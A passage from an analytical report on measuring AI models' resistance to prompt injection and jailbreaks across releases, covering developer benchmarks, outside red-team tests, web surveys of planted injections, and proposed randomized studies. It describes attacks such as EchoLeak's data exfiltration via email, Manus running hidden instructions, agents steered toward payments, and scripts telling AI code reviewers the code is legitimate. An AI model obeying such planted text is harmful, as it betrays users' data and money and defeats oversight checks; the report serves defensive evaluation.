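Developers can reply that the failures come from narrow training, and that large and varied training does protect against new attacks. This is why OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many different defenders, and its results for GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks also suggest that such training works. PIPETTE offers independent support, because its models resisted attacks in tests where the attacks and user tasks had not appeared in their training. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a jailbreak study that compared training sets of the same size and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the set covered more techniques.

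Protection against new attacks may depend as much on what a model learns to look for as on which attacks it sees in training. Learning to check actions against the user's request seems to carry over to new attacks better than memorizing old ones, since an attacker who rewords an injection still cannot change what the user asked for. In their earlier paper, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's request. With this reasoning, the success rate of unseen pre-written attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%, and that of the adaptive attack fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. After further training on varied attacks, six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on average, and none exceeded 10%.

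Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 shows how this might look in a commercial model. One pre-written attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI, which adapts its attacks and had up to 529 attempts at each scenario, succeeded in 6. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the same pre-written attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios and AutoPI in 42.9%. Adapting the attacks therefore helped greatly against Qwen but hardly at all against Haiku 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis contrast this with the published defences that adaptive attacks broke at least 95% of the time, though the attackers and their budgets differed. AutoPI also used a mid-sized open model to generate its attacks, and criminals may have better models.

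A good result on unseen attacks can also be misleading. SecAlign, the forerunner of MetaSecAlign, was trained on two simple kinds of attack and, in tests, resisted stronger ones it had not seen. But nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it, and adaptive attacks later broke MetaSecAlign.

### Telling the two views apart

For a stricter test, a developer could train a model on 33 of the 34 techniques in AutoPI's catalogue, let an adaptive attacker use only the remaining one, and repeat this for each technique. If the model resisted nearly all of the held-back techniques, it would have learned something general. If each one worked until the developer trained against it, fixes would protect only against techniques the developer already knew. Restricting the attacker matters because an attacker free to choose may neglect the technique that works, as happened with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

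Repeated rounds would show whether the stock of weaknesses is shrinking. After each fix, the developer would train a new attacker against the hardened model, using the same computing power and the same underlying attacker model, and record how much effort it took to find the next working technique. A steady rise in effort would support the view that the stock is limited, while no change would support the view that it is open-ended. The underlying model has to stay the same because a better attacker can find more weaknesses even when fewer remain. PIPETTE stopped after one round, and Tava ran twelve without testing the defender on other attacks.

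OpenAI's claim could hold even if the supply of new attacks is endless. If each new technique takes twice as much effort to find as the last, most thieves would still give up. But if the effort stays the same, each fix gains the developer only the time until someone finds the next attack.

If a released product has a limited stock of weaknesses, a growing share of outsiders' reports should match attacks the developer had already found. The developer would need to count weaknesses inherited from earlier models separately from those introduced by a new model or feature, as Ozment and Schechter did with OpenBSD's old and new code. Otherwise, a product that gains features quickly could appear to have endless weaknesses even while the old ones were running out.

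## How resistance to attack has changed across successive releases

OpenAI has not published the records needed to count weaknesses in this way. But OpenAI and Anthropic both publish test scores for each new model, and they report large gains in resistance to prompt injection over the past year.

### OpenAI's scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

The longest series comes from two tests that plant instructions in the results a model gets back from its tools. One uses known attacks on connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. The other uses stronger attacks on web search and on function calling, where the model operates software that a developer has connected to it. In its July 2026 system card, OpenAI gives these shares of attacks resisted, with no figure for GPT-5.5 on the harder test:

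| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

On the harder test, the failure rate fell from 57.7% to 9.0%. Terra, one of the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, was more resistant than the most capable model, scoring 94.6%. Luna, another cheaper model, scored 89.7%.

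According to VentureBeat, the only injection result in GPT-5.5's April 2026 system card was a perfect score on connectors. Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red could reliably break the same model, so its resistance to known attacks evidently did not extend to GPT-Red's.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red reports tougher tests. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which are injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In a replica of a public competition from late 2025, less than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. On the hardest sets of attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. The GPT-Red announcement adds that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that it had a sixth as many failures on the hardest direct test as OpenAI's best model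 from four months earlier.

Depending on the test, then, GPT-5.6 gives way to anything from one attack in 2,000 to nearly one in two.

### Why one model gets such different scores

Much of the difference comes from how closely a test resembles the training. The 0.05% figure is for attacks by GPT-Red, the same system whose attacks OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.6. For the held-out sets, OpenAI set aside one collection of tasks from each main area, such as web search, and left out agentic coding altogether. It also sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.

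These held-out results are the most informative about new attacks, but they do not measure how often attacks would succeed in real use. OpenAI chose attacks that had worked before, and a criminal's typical attempt is probably weaker. OpenAI also warns that ambiguous cases and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so some of the failures may be faults in the test.

Resistance also depends on where the attack arrives. A model can learn to resist direct injections by treating the developer's rules as overriding any conflicting message in the conversation, but to resist indirect ones it must separate the useful content of an email or web page from the planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the success rates for indirect injections that OpenAI added to the system card on August 3. On average,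 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol's rate for indirect injections is about 75 times its rate for direct ones.

Scores also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. When OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One had appeared to succeed, but a manual check found a grading error. The attackers had targeted older models and could not revise their attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks, sometimes succeeded in the same kind of scenario.

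### Grading a model with the attacker that helped to train it

A test made from attacks that beat an older model exaggerates progress, even if nobody has trained on it. Suppose two models each fail against 10% of all possible attacks, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks that beat the older model on both, the older model resists none and the newer one resists about 900, even though they are equally strong overall. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion should be smaller than this. But it could still be substantial, because attacks that an early GPT-Red had tailored to one defender often failed against others.

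OpenAI avoids this problem when it has GPT-Red search for new attacks on each model, as in the replica of the competition, but that comparison has a different bias. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and had learned to exploit their weaknesses, but it had not trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Both facts make GPT-5.6 look stronger relative to its predecessors than it would against an attacker with equal experience of every model.

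The fake chain-of-thought result has a similar limitation. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered these attacks, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its direct tests resemble its training material. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% shows that OpenAI can make a whole class of attack mostly ineffective within a few releases, even though the attacks vary in wording and in what they ask for. But it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against a new class of attack.

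Other evidence suggests that some of the improvement is general. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models that had not taken part in it. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, up to nearly twice as often. Nobody had selected those attacks for beating the earlier models, so selection does not explain the difference. A factor of two is much smaller than the other figures, however. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on TensorTrust, a set of attacks from an online game that OpenAI did not create. The model does not seem to have become more resistant by refusing work, because OpenAI found its ordinary abilities unaffected and tested separately for excessive refusals.

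### GPT-6 Astra

Resistance improved again in the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injections, up from 96.23%, which means the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

OpenAI measured this with the automated GPT-Red tests it introduced for GPT-5.6, and it trained Astra with an extended version of the GPT-Red method. The tests may therefore favour the newer model more than before, because another generation has now been trained against the same family of attackers.

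The averages also count every query the attacker makes, including early drafts that it later improves. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would succeed about 98% of the time at Sol's rate and 19% of the time at Astra's. An eighteenfold drop in the success rate per query therefore does not necessarily mean an eighteenfold drop in the number of targets an attacker can eventually break.

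OpenAI has dropped both tests in the table above because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show differences between them. Attacks in the harder test still succeeded against Sol 9% of the time in July. The score on the direct test is 99.99%, so it can barely improve. Dropping each test ends a series of results that outsiders could have followed, and any replacement will start with a lower score that doesn't show whether the product has become weaker.

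The gains against injection did not extend to jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI reported that, without safeguards around the model, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapted their jailbreaks over several turns. It called these results "directional rather than definitive". GPT-Red had been trained less on jailbreaks, which may explain the difference. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says that it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch after February 2026, and that for GPT-5.6 it worked mainly on the classifiers around the model. For Astra, it invested more in the model itself.

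Astra improved on the jailbreak tests, which used a better method than the injection tests. The adaptive attackers were quite different from those OpenAI used in training. A second test used fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker that had produced no training data. The older models' low scores on the fixed prompts mean little, as OpenAI notes, because attackers wrote those prompts specifically to break earlier models. Astra's high scores are more meaningful because some of the attacks came from an unfamiliar source.

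### The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6

These comparisons are between one model and the next, but on August 6 OpenAI updated a product that people were already using. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published with the update, new versions of Sol and Luna would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Models act with tools most often in those two products, so the update did not reach many of the users most exposed to prompt injection.

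The document's only injection score is for known attacks on connectors. The August version of Sol resisted 100% of them, as GPT-5.5 Instant had at its launch. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant had resisted 99.8%. OpenAI leaves the July version of Sol out of this comparison, but the earlier system card also gave it a score of 100%. A test on which every version scores nearly 100% can reveal a serious decline but not an improvement. The August version's score is mildly reassuring because the model was at its lowest reasoning setting, where it spends the least time thinking before it answers. On jailbreaks, OpenAI again found it comparable to recent models.

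The only direct comparisons between July and August that are relevant to attacks cover dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. The table shows the share of Sol's responses that were safe.

| Requests | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, most dangerous | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Biology, useful for good or harm | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Cybersecurity, from real use | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic | 99.8% | 98.2% |

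Three scores rose and one fell. The failure rate on cybersecurity requests from real use dropped from 1.9% to 0.1%, while the rate on synthetic ones rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. OpenAI's tables do not give the number of requests, so some of these changes may be noise. If both cybersecurity changes are real, whether the update made the model safer depends on which set criminals' requests more closely resemble.

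GPT-5.5 Instant, which the update replaced, had received updates in May and June. On difficult prompts about nonviolent crime, a category that presumably includes fraud, its share of safe responses rose from 95.7% at launch to 98.4% in May and 98.7% in June. The August version of Sol reached 99.7%. OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low early scores. Still, the two updates show that a developer can improve a product's behaviour between major releases.

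A new model can also lose such gains. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant improved from 83.9% safe responses at launch to 96.7% after the June update, but the August Sol scored 90.1%, a decline OpenAI calls statistically significant. In live experiments with the new model, however, OpenAI did not observe an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it planned to investigate why the results disagreed. Self-harm is a very different subject from fraud, but the case shows that test scores and behaviour in actual use can change differently after an update.

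### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser, in August 2025. When it introduced Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, it retested several models with three levels of protection. Anthropic's attacker combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the attack success rates that Anthropic reported.

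| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The table provides some of the clearest evidence that hardening a product after release works, because it separates the effect of a new model from that of new safeguards. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 made no difference to the attack success rate without safeguards, while moving to Opus 4.5 cut it by about two fifths. The improved safeguards cut it by 80% or more for every model, so Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was much harder to attack than Opus 4.5 with the old ones. Users of an older model could get most of the benefit without waiting for a new one.

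Anthropic ran the test itself. Each figure rests on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but at 100 attempts per environment, that may be only a few dozen environments. Attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attempts suggests. The figures also do not show whether the new safeguards would resist an attacker who had studied them.

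Later figures come from different tests, which makes the trend hard to follow. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. These figures do not mean that Anthropic's safeguards had become worse. A safeguard that stops most individual attempts can still fail at least once in 200, and operating a whole graphical interface may expose a model to attacks that a browser does not.

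Anthropic's May 2026 browser test of Opus 4.8 used 129 environments. VentureBeat reported that the rate of successful hijacking before safeguards engaged was 31%, nearly four times the 8.0% for Opus 4.5. These figures do not show that the newer model was four times as vulnerable, because the attacks, the environments and perhaps the unit of counting had changed between the tests.

Opus 5 followed two months later. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards, and no successes in 129 scenarios in "auto mode". That mode checks what Claude reads for injections, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before Claude takes them. The 3.70% is far below the earlier 31%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Forty of 129 environments is 31.0%, whereas no whole number out of 129 gives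 3.70%, so the first could be a share of environments and the second a share of attempts. A model that failed occasionally in many environments would look much better by the second measure.

Anthropic's own summary is less precise but easier to trust as a comparison, because the company ran Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 through the same evaluations. It found that Opus 5 performed comparably to or better than Opus 4.8 in all of its safety tests for agents, with the largest gains against injection in coding, computer use and browsing. Such gains can come with losses elsewhere, as when early versions of Opus 5.5 became worse at resisting instructions in pasted text.

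### Outside tests of prompt injection

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, has run models from both developers through one benchmark. It contains 1,130 distinct indirect injections in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The Space Lab lists the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
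|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate of successful attacks fell by nearly two thirds on a single test, which is a more believable measure of one release's progress than the browser figures. The gap between the two companies is larger. If this benchmark resembles the attacks an attacker would use, he would succeed ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

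OpenAI's indirect figure of 3.77% for Sol is compatible with Gray Swan's 20%. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 3.77% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. Gray Swan's figure may be lower than 44% because its attacks were weaker on average than GPT-Red's, or because their successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

The ranking warrants some caution because Anthropic published Gray Swan's figures for Opus 5 in its own documentation, and developers choose which outside results to publish. The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks, so if developers start training on similar ones, scores will improve faster than resistance to new kinds of attack.

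An earlier Gray Swan result is hard to compare with the Opus 5 figure because it appears to come from a different benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with UK AISI. The Decoder reported that attackers beat Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time within ten attempts, using attacks it described as "very strong", and that rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 ran as high as 92%. The 2.0% rate for Opus 5, less than a year later, is about one-seventeenth of the Opus 4.5 rate, but nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the fall comes from better models and how much from easier attacks.

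The 2025 competition that OpenAI copied is another outside source of attacks. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful without its final reply giving the user any hint of it. The competition covered tool use, coding and computer use. OpenAI describes the human attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted as based on function calling, so its perfect score probably doesn't cover coding or computer use.

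Outsiders can compare developers only on what they disclose. VentureBeat reviewed system cards from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of use, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, though it has since disclosed much more. Google published no prompt injection results in its documents for Gemini 3.x, and Meta relied on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo.

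### How long experts take to break the safeguards

UK AISI measures resistance to jailbreaks by how much effort its experts need to get past a system's safeguards, rather than by the attack success rate. It has reported a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, but it found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model is closer to what matters to a criminal than a success rate on a fixed set of prompts, but a ratio of efforts can be misleading without the absolute times. If the weaker model took ten minutes to jailbreak, the stronger one would take less than seven hours. That might discourage someone acting on impulse, but an organised group could easily spend that long. The group might also need to do the work only once, if the same jailbreak then worked for thousands of requests.

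Protection also varies within a single product. On one model, UK AISI's experts needed hours to break the safeguards for one category of harmful request but only minutes for another. A developer that reports a large gain in one category may have barely improved the others.

UK AISI thinks safeguards improve because developers put effort into them, not because models become more capable. FAR.AI's findings are consistent with this, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are advanced models and each was jailbroken for under $300. If UK AISI is right, a developer has to keep working on safeguards even as its models improve, and a competitor that doesn't will remain an easy target.

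In the institute's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, universal jailbreaks often took only hours. This doesn't establish that progress has stalled, because those times are not comparable with the time an ordinary attacker would need. The testers had a view into OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI also gave them the exact wording of its policies.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI notes that many testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. If a new product takes these testers as long to break as its predecessor did, it may have become stronger. Automated methods for finding jailbreaks are improving too, so the hours of expert labour measured today may overstate how many an attack will take next year.

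There is much less evidence on fraud. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests, such as requests for help committing fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it can take actions. That result concerns requests a model can recognise as harmful, and the false landlord's letter is not recognisably harmful.

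## What is known about prompt-injection attacks on products in use

All of these scores come from attacks that developers or their testers staged. There are four kinds of evidence about attacks on products in everyday use: malicious text found on web pages, researchers' demonstrations that a released product follows instructions in such text, criminals' use of such text against real users, and losses of money or data traced back to an injection.

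None of these proves the next. For example, an instruction to empty a visitor's bank account can stay on a web page for years without any agent reading it, and a researcher can break a product that criminals never attack.

### Malicious text on web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect injections on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages every month. A program first picked out pages containing phrases typical of injections. Most of these were research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google used Gemini to classify whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject or looked out of place. People then checked the results.

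Many of the injections were harmless. Some site owners played pranks, such as making an AI assistant change its tone, and others asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses told assistants to promote them over their competitors. Some owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious injections tried to steal data or delete files on a user's machine. Google thought these were crude. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individuals, and attackers did not yet seem to be making much use of the stronger methods that researchers had published in 2025.

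Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Google gave only the percentage, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in a million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were meant to extract secrets or an AI system's hidden instructions, and another 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database. The largest group, 8,469 injections, was meant to make AI systems produce garbage. Thousands more were defensive, for example forbidding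 AI systems to reuse personal information.

A single website owner could have caused the whole 32% rise by adding a line to 54 pages, if Google's malicious category was about as large as the 170 theft and command injections in this study. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 websites, and some owners had put the same text on hundreds of pages. Google's conclusion that interest in these attacks is growing is plausible, but the 32% rise does not measure the number of attackers.

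Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. The sample could not include pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025, so this figure is only weak evidence of slow growth. Removals are common. In January 2026, the researchers revisited the injections placed in ordinary page elements and found that about a third were gone.

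The researchers then tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text, and in 1.1% or fewer with each of the other formats, which preserve clues that the text was hidden. Small open models followed injections in 4.2% of all their runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Some of the rates are low partly because long pages exceeded the amount of text the models could read, so the models gave no usable answer. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it.

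These figures imply, very roughly, that a commercial model reading random public pages would follow an injection about once in 20 million pages, usually with trivial results. An agent's actual risk could be much higher. The models in this test only wrote summaries, whereas an agent can send emails or spend money. A malicious site can show its injection only to AI agents and serve the archive a harmless page. Attackers can also email injections directly to their targets, which no search of the public web would detect.

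### Flaws that researchers find in released products

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. A single email could make Copilot send company data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11 under the name EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack evaded a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injections.

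Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, whereas OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Microsoft told the press that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Microsoft is best placed to know this, but it has an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot check it. The attack that Reddy and Gujral call the first "real-world" exploit of its kind was a demonstration on a real product.

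Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected Copilot's users but not users of other products with similar weaknesses. The blogger Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which gave a model access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

The security firm Salt Labs found another weakness in Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus detected a hidden instruction in the researchers' first test email and warned its user, but the researchers concluded that it had tried to carry out the instruction and that only a security check had stopped it. When they disguised the instruction, Manus ran their simple test code before warning the user. The flaw no longer exists, but the case shows why a developer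 that measures protection by counting warnings may overestimate it.

Attacks can also succeed again after developers strengthen a product. Anthropic greatly improved the safeguards on Claude for Chrome in 2025. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that Claude for Chrome was among the agents that four research teams broke within ten days in July 2026.

This does not prove that the hardening failed. More than 1% of attack attempts had still succeeded against the improved safeguards in Anthropic's tests, so a determined team could expect to find many flaws. To judge whether the hardening worked, we would need to know whether breaking the product took more effort than a year earlier. The number of flaws that researchers report is a poor measure of that effort, because it also rises when more researchers look for them.

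### Attacks by criminals, and their victims

The security firm Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week as Google. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, and another that tried to redirect agents' payments to a donation link. A third injection looked like a test to identify vulnerable AI systems. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought the use of the same templates on several websites pointed to organised tooling.

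In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Attackers were therefore still interested in payments after Google's study. Extending Google's trend would take another search of the same archive, since a few particular websites can't show whether it continued. Confirming that an agent had obeyed the hidden text would take a payment record, because the text shows only what its author wanted.

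Some attackers have targeted a particular AI system. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers run their own code on a platform called Workers. In March 2026, its security team found Workers scripts designed to mislead its detection systems, according to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026). The customers behind such scripts wanted to relay internet traffic through the platform. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes one script that contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. Cloudflare's team flagged the script anyway during routine analysis.

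Palo Alto Networks, another security company, has reported its first case of an injection aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. As in the Cloudflare case, the attackers' immediate aim was to get past a check, not to rob an agent's user. Tests built around browsing agents and stolen data would not measure how well AI reviewers resist such attacks.

Confirming a loss is harder than finding an attack. Someone has to notice the loss, trace it to an agent, work out that planted text misled the agent, and report it publicly. The searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues could not have identified victims, because they examined web pages, not the agents that visited them. A lack of reported losses would therefore be weak evidence that losses are rare.

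### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers can learn more from their own records. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the older model's last reply and has a new model write that reply instead. Automated graders then estimate how often the new replies break OpenAI's rules or show other unwanted behaviour.

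OpenAI tested whether ordinary conversations can predict how a model will behave after release, using about 1.3 million of them. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and it later compared them with what happened in use. Across several models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst were much further off. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, reports that in 12 of 13 cases the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about the rate expected by chance. Thirteen cases are few, but ordinary conversations seem to predict ordinary behaviour better than difficult prompts do.

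OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden output at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5. It expected, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Only two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unacceptable responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These changes may not be real, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold at which about one comparison in ten will look significant by chance alone.

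This flat forecast is consistent with GPT-5.6's large gains against GPT-Red, because GPT-Red attacks the model every time, while most people in a random sample of ChatGPT conversations are not attacking anything. A model's resistance to attacks could improve greatly or decline without any visible change in its average behaviour.

Rarity is part of the reason. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If an attack succeeds in one of every 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing a successful attack. Yet at that rate, there would be about ten successful attacks a day on a product that handles 100 million conversations daily.

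The simulation also cannot reproduce an attacker who adapts, because it only replaces one reply in a finished conversation. A real attacker would read the new reply and change their approach.

The sample and the grading also limit the forecast. OpenAI used only text conversations from users who let it train on their data, and a careful criminal would probably not allow that. Its graders looked for forbidden content, but an agent may forward its user's emails to a stranger without producing any forbidden content. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement.

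A version for agents could come closer to measuring injection. OpenAI has replayed 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, with a second model imitating the tools' responses. At first an automated judge could usually tell these imitations from real sessions. After the second model was given more information, such as the original files and past tool responses, the judge did little better than chance. A developer could plant injections in replays like these to test a new model in realistic surroundings without endangering anyone, though it would still have to guess what criminals will try.

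### Why public data cannot yet show a trend

The public has no way of knowing whether criminals carried out fewer successful prompt injections this year than last, even if the number halved. OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates from tests, but not how many injections their agents encounter in use or how many of those succeed. Outsiders can count malicious pages, but they cannot see how often agents visit them, and a page poses a risk only if agents read it.

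If developers did publish the attacks they detect, the totals could still be misleading. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed in one year and the developer detects half of them. The next year, hardening cuts the number to 700, but better monitoring catches 90% of them. The published count would rise from 500 to 630 even though successful attacks had fallen by 30%. Similarly, if a developer monitored less carefully, its published count could fall even though successful attacks had risen.

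Totals are also hard to interpret because exposure is growing. TechRadar notes that people are connecting agents to more of their accounts, and quotes a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

Victims often have no reason to suspect an injection, as when GPT-5.3-codex leaked a simulated user's login credentials while answering his question correctly. If a real thief used such credentials months later, the victim might blame a weak password or a breach at another company. A payment made by an agent may look to the bank like any other payment from the customer's account. The share of victims who notice may also change from year to year, so we cannot assume that the true figure is a fixed multiple of the reported one.

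### How a study could show one

A developer could learn whether a fix reduces harm by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its agent's accounts at first and to the rest, say, four weeks later. Use may grow and attackers may change their methods during those weeks, but both halves would experience the same changes, so a difference in successful attacks between them would be due to the fix or to chance. For business customers, the developer should randomly assign whole companies instead of individual employees, since a hijacked agent might pass an injection on to its user's colleagues.

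The developer would take a random sample of sessions from both halves and look for actions the users had not requested. The people or programs reviewing the sessions should use the same detection method throughout and have no information about which half each session came from. Counting warnings would not work, because the fix might itself produce more of them.

Planted test content would show how many attacks the reviewers miss. The developer could email harmless injections to users who consent, such as requests for the agent to add a particular word to a summary. It would know how many it had sent, so it could calculate their true success rate in each half. If the reviewers spotted 80 of 100 planted injections that had succeeded, and also found 40 real attacks, the true number of real attacks would be about 50. It would probably be higher if criminals hid their attacks better than the testers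 did.

Some of the planted injections should be held-out attacks, and a separate red team could write adaptive attacks against both versions.

The study would have to be very large to detect a change in real attacks. For an 80% chance of detecting a fix that halves successful attacks, it would need about 75 successes, 50 in the half without the fix and 25 in the half with it. If attacks succeed in one session in a million, that means reviewing about 50 million sessions in each half, which only automated reviewers could do. Multimillion-dollar thefts would be too rare for even this study to measure, so the developer would have to rely on planted content to learn whether the fix stops them.

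Comparing the half of a product's users who have the fix with the half who don't would also miss deterrence, because attackers cannot tell which accounts have it. If a thief gives up because half of his usual attempts now fail, both groups benefit equally, and the comparison doesn't show that benefit. The developer could partly solve this by introducing the fix one country or language at a time and checking whether attempts fall where everyone has it. To find out whether the thief had moved to a competitor's product, the developer would also need the competitor's figures.

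When a developer would release an update gradually anyway, choosing at random who gets it first does little harm, though no developer should delay fixing a serious flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Google already compares products with a new defence switched on and off, but only in simulated attacks. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show that a developer can record a prediction before release and publish how it turned out. To test a claim about risk "over time", a developer would need to repeat the comparison for several successive fixes and publish the estimated totals of sessions, attempts, successes and losses each time.

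## Why fraud can be reduced without being eliminated

Most fraudsters who use AI products open accounts like other customers and ask for translations, letters and pictures, rather than hijacking someone's agent. These requests pass through the developer's systems, so OpenAI and Anthropic can investigate suspicious accounts, and both have described scams they found. Their descriptions give outsiders a closer view of this kind of fraud than of prompt injection in everyday use.

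### From first contact to payment

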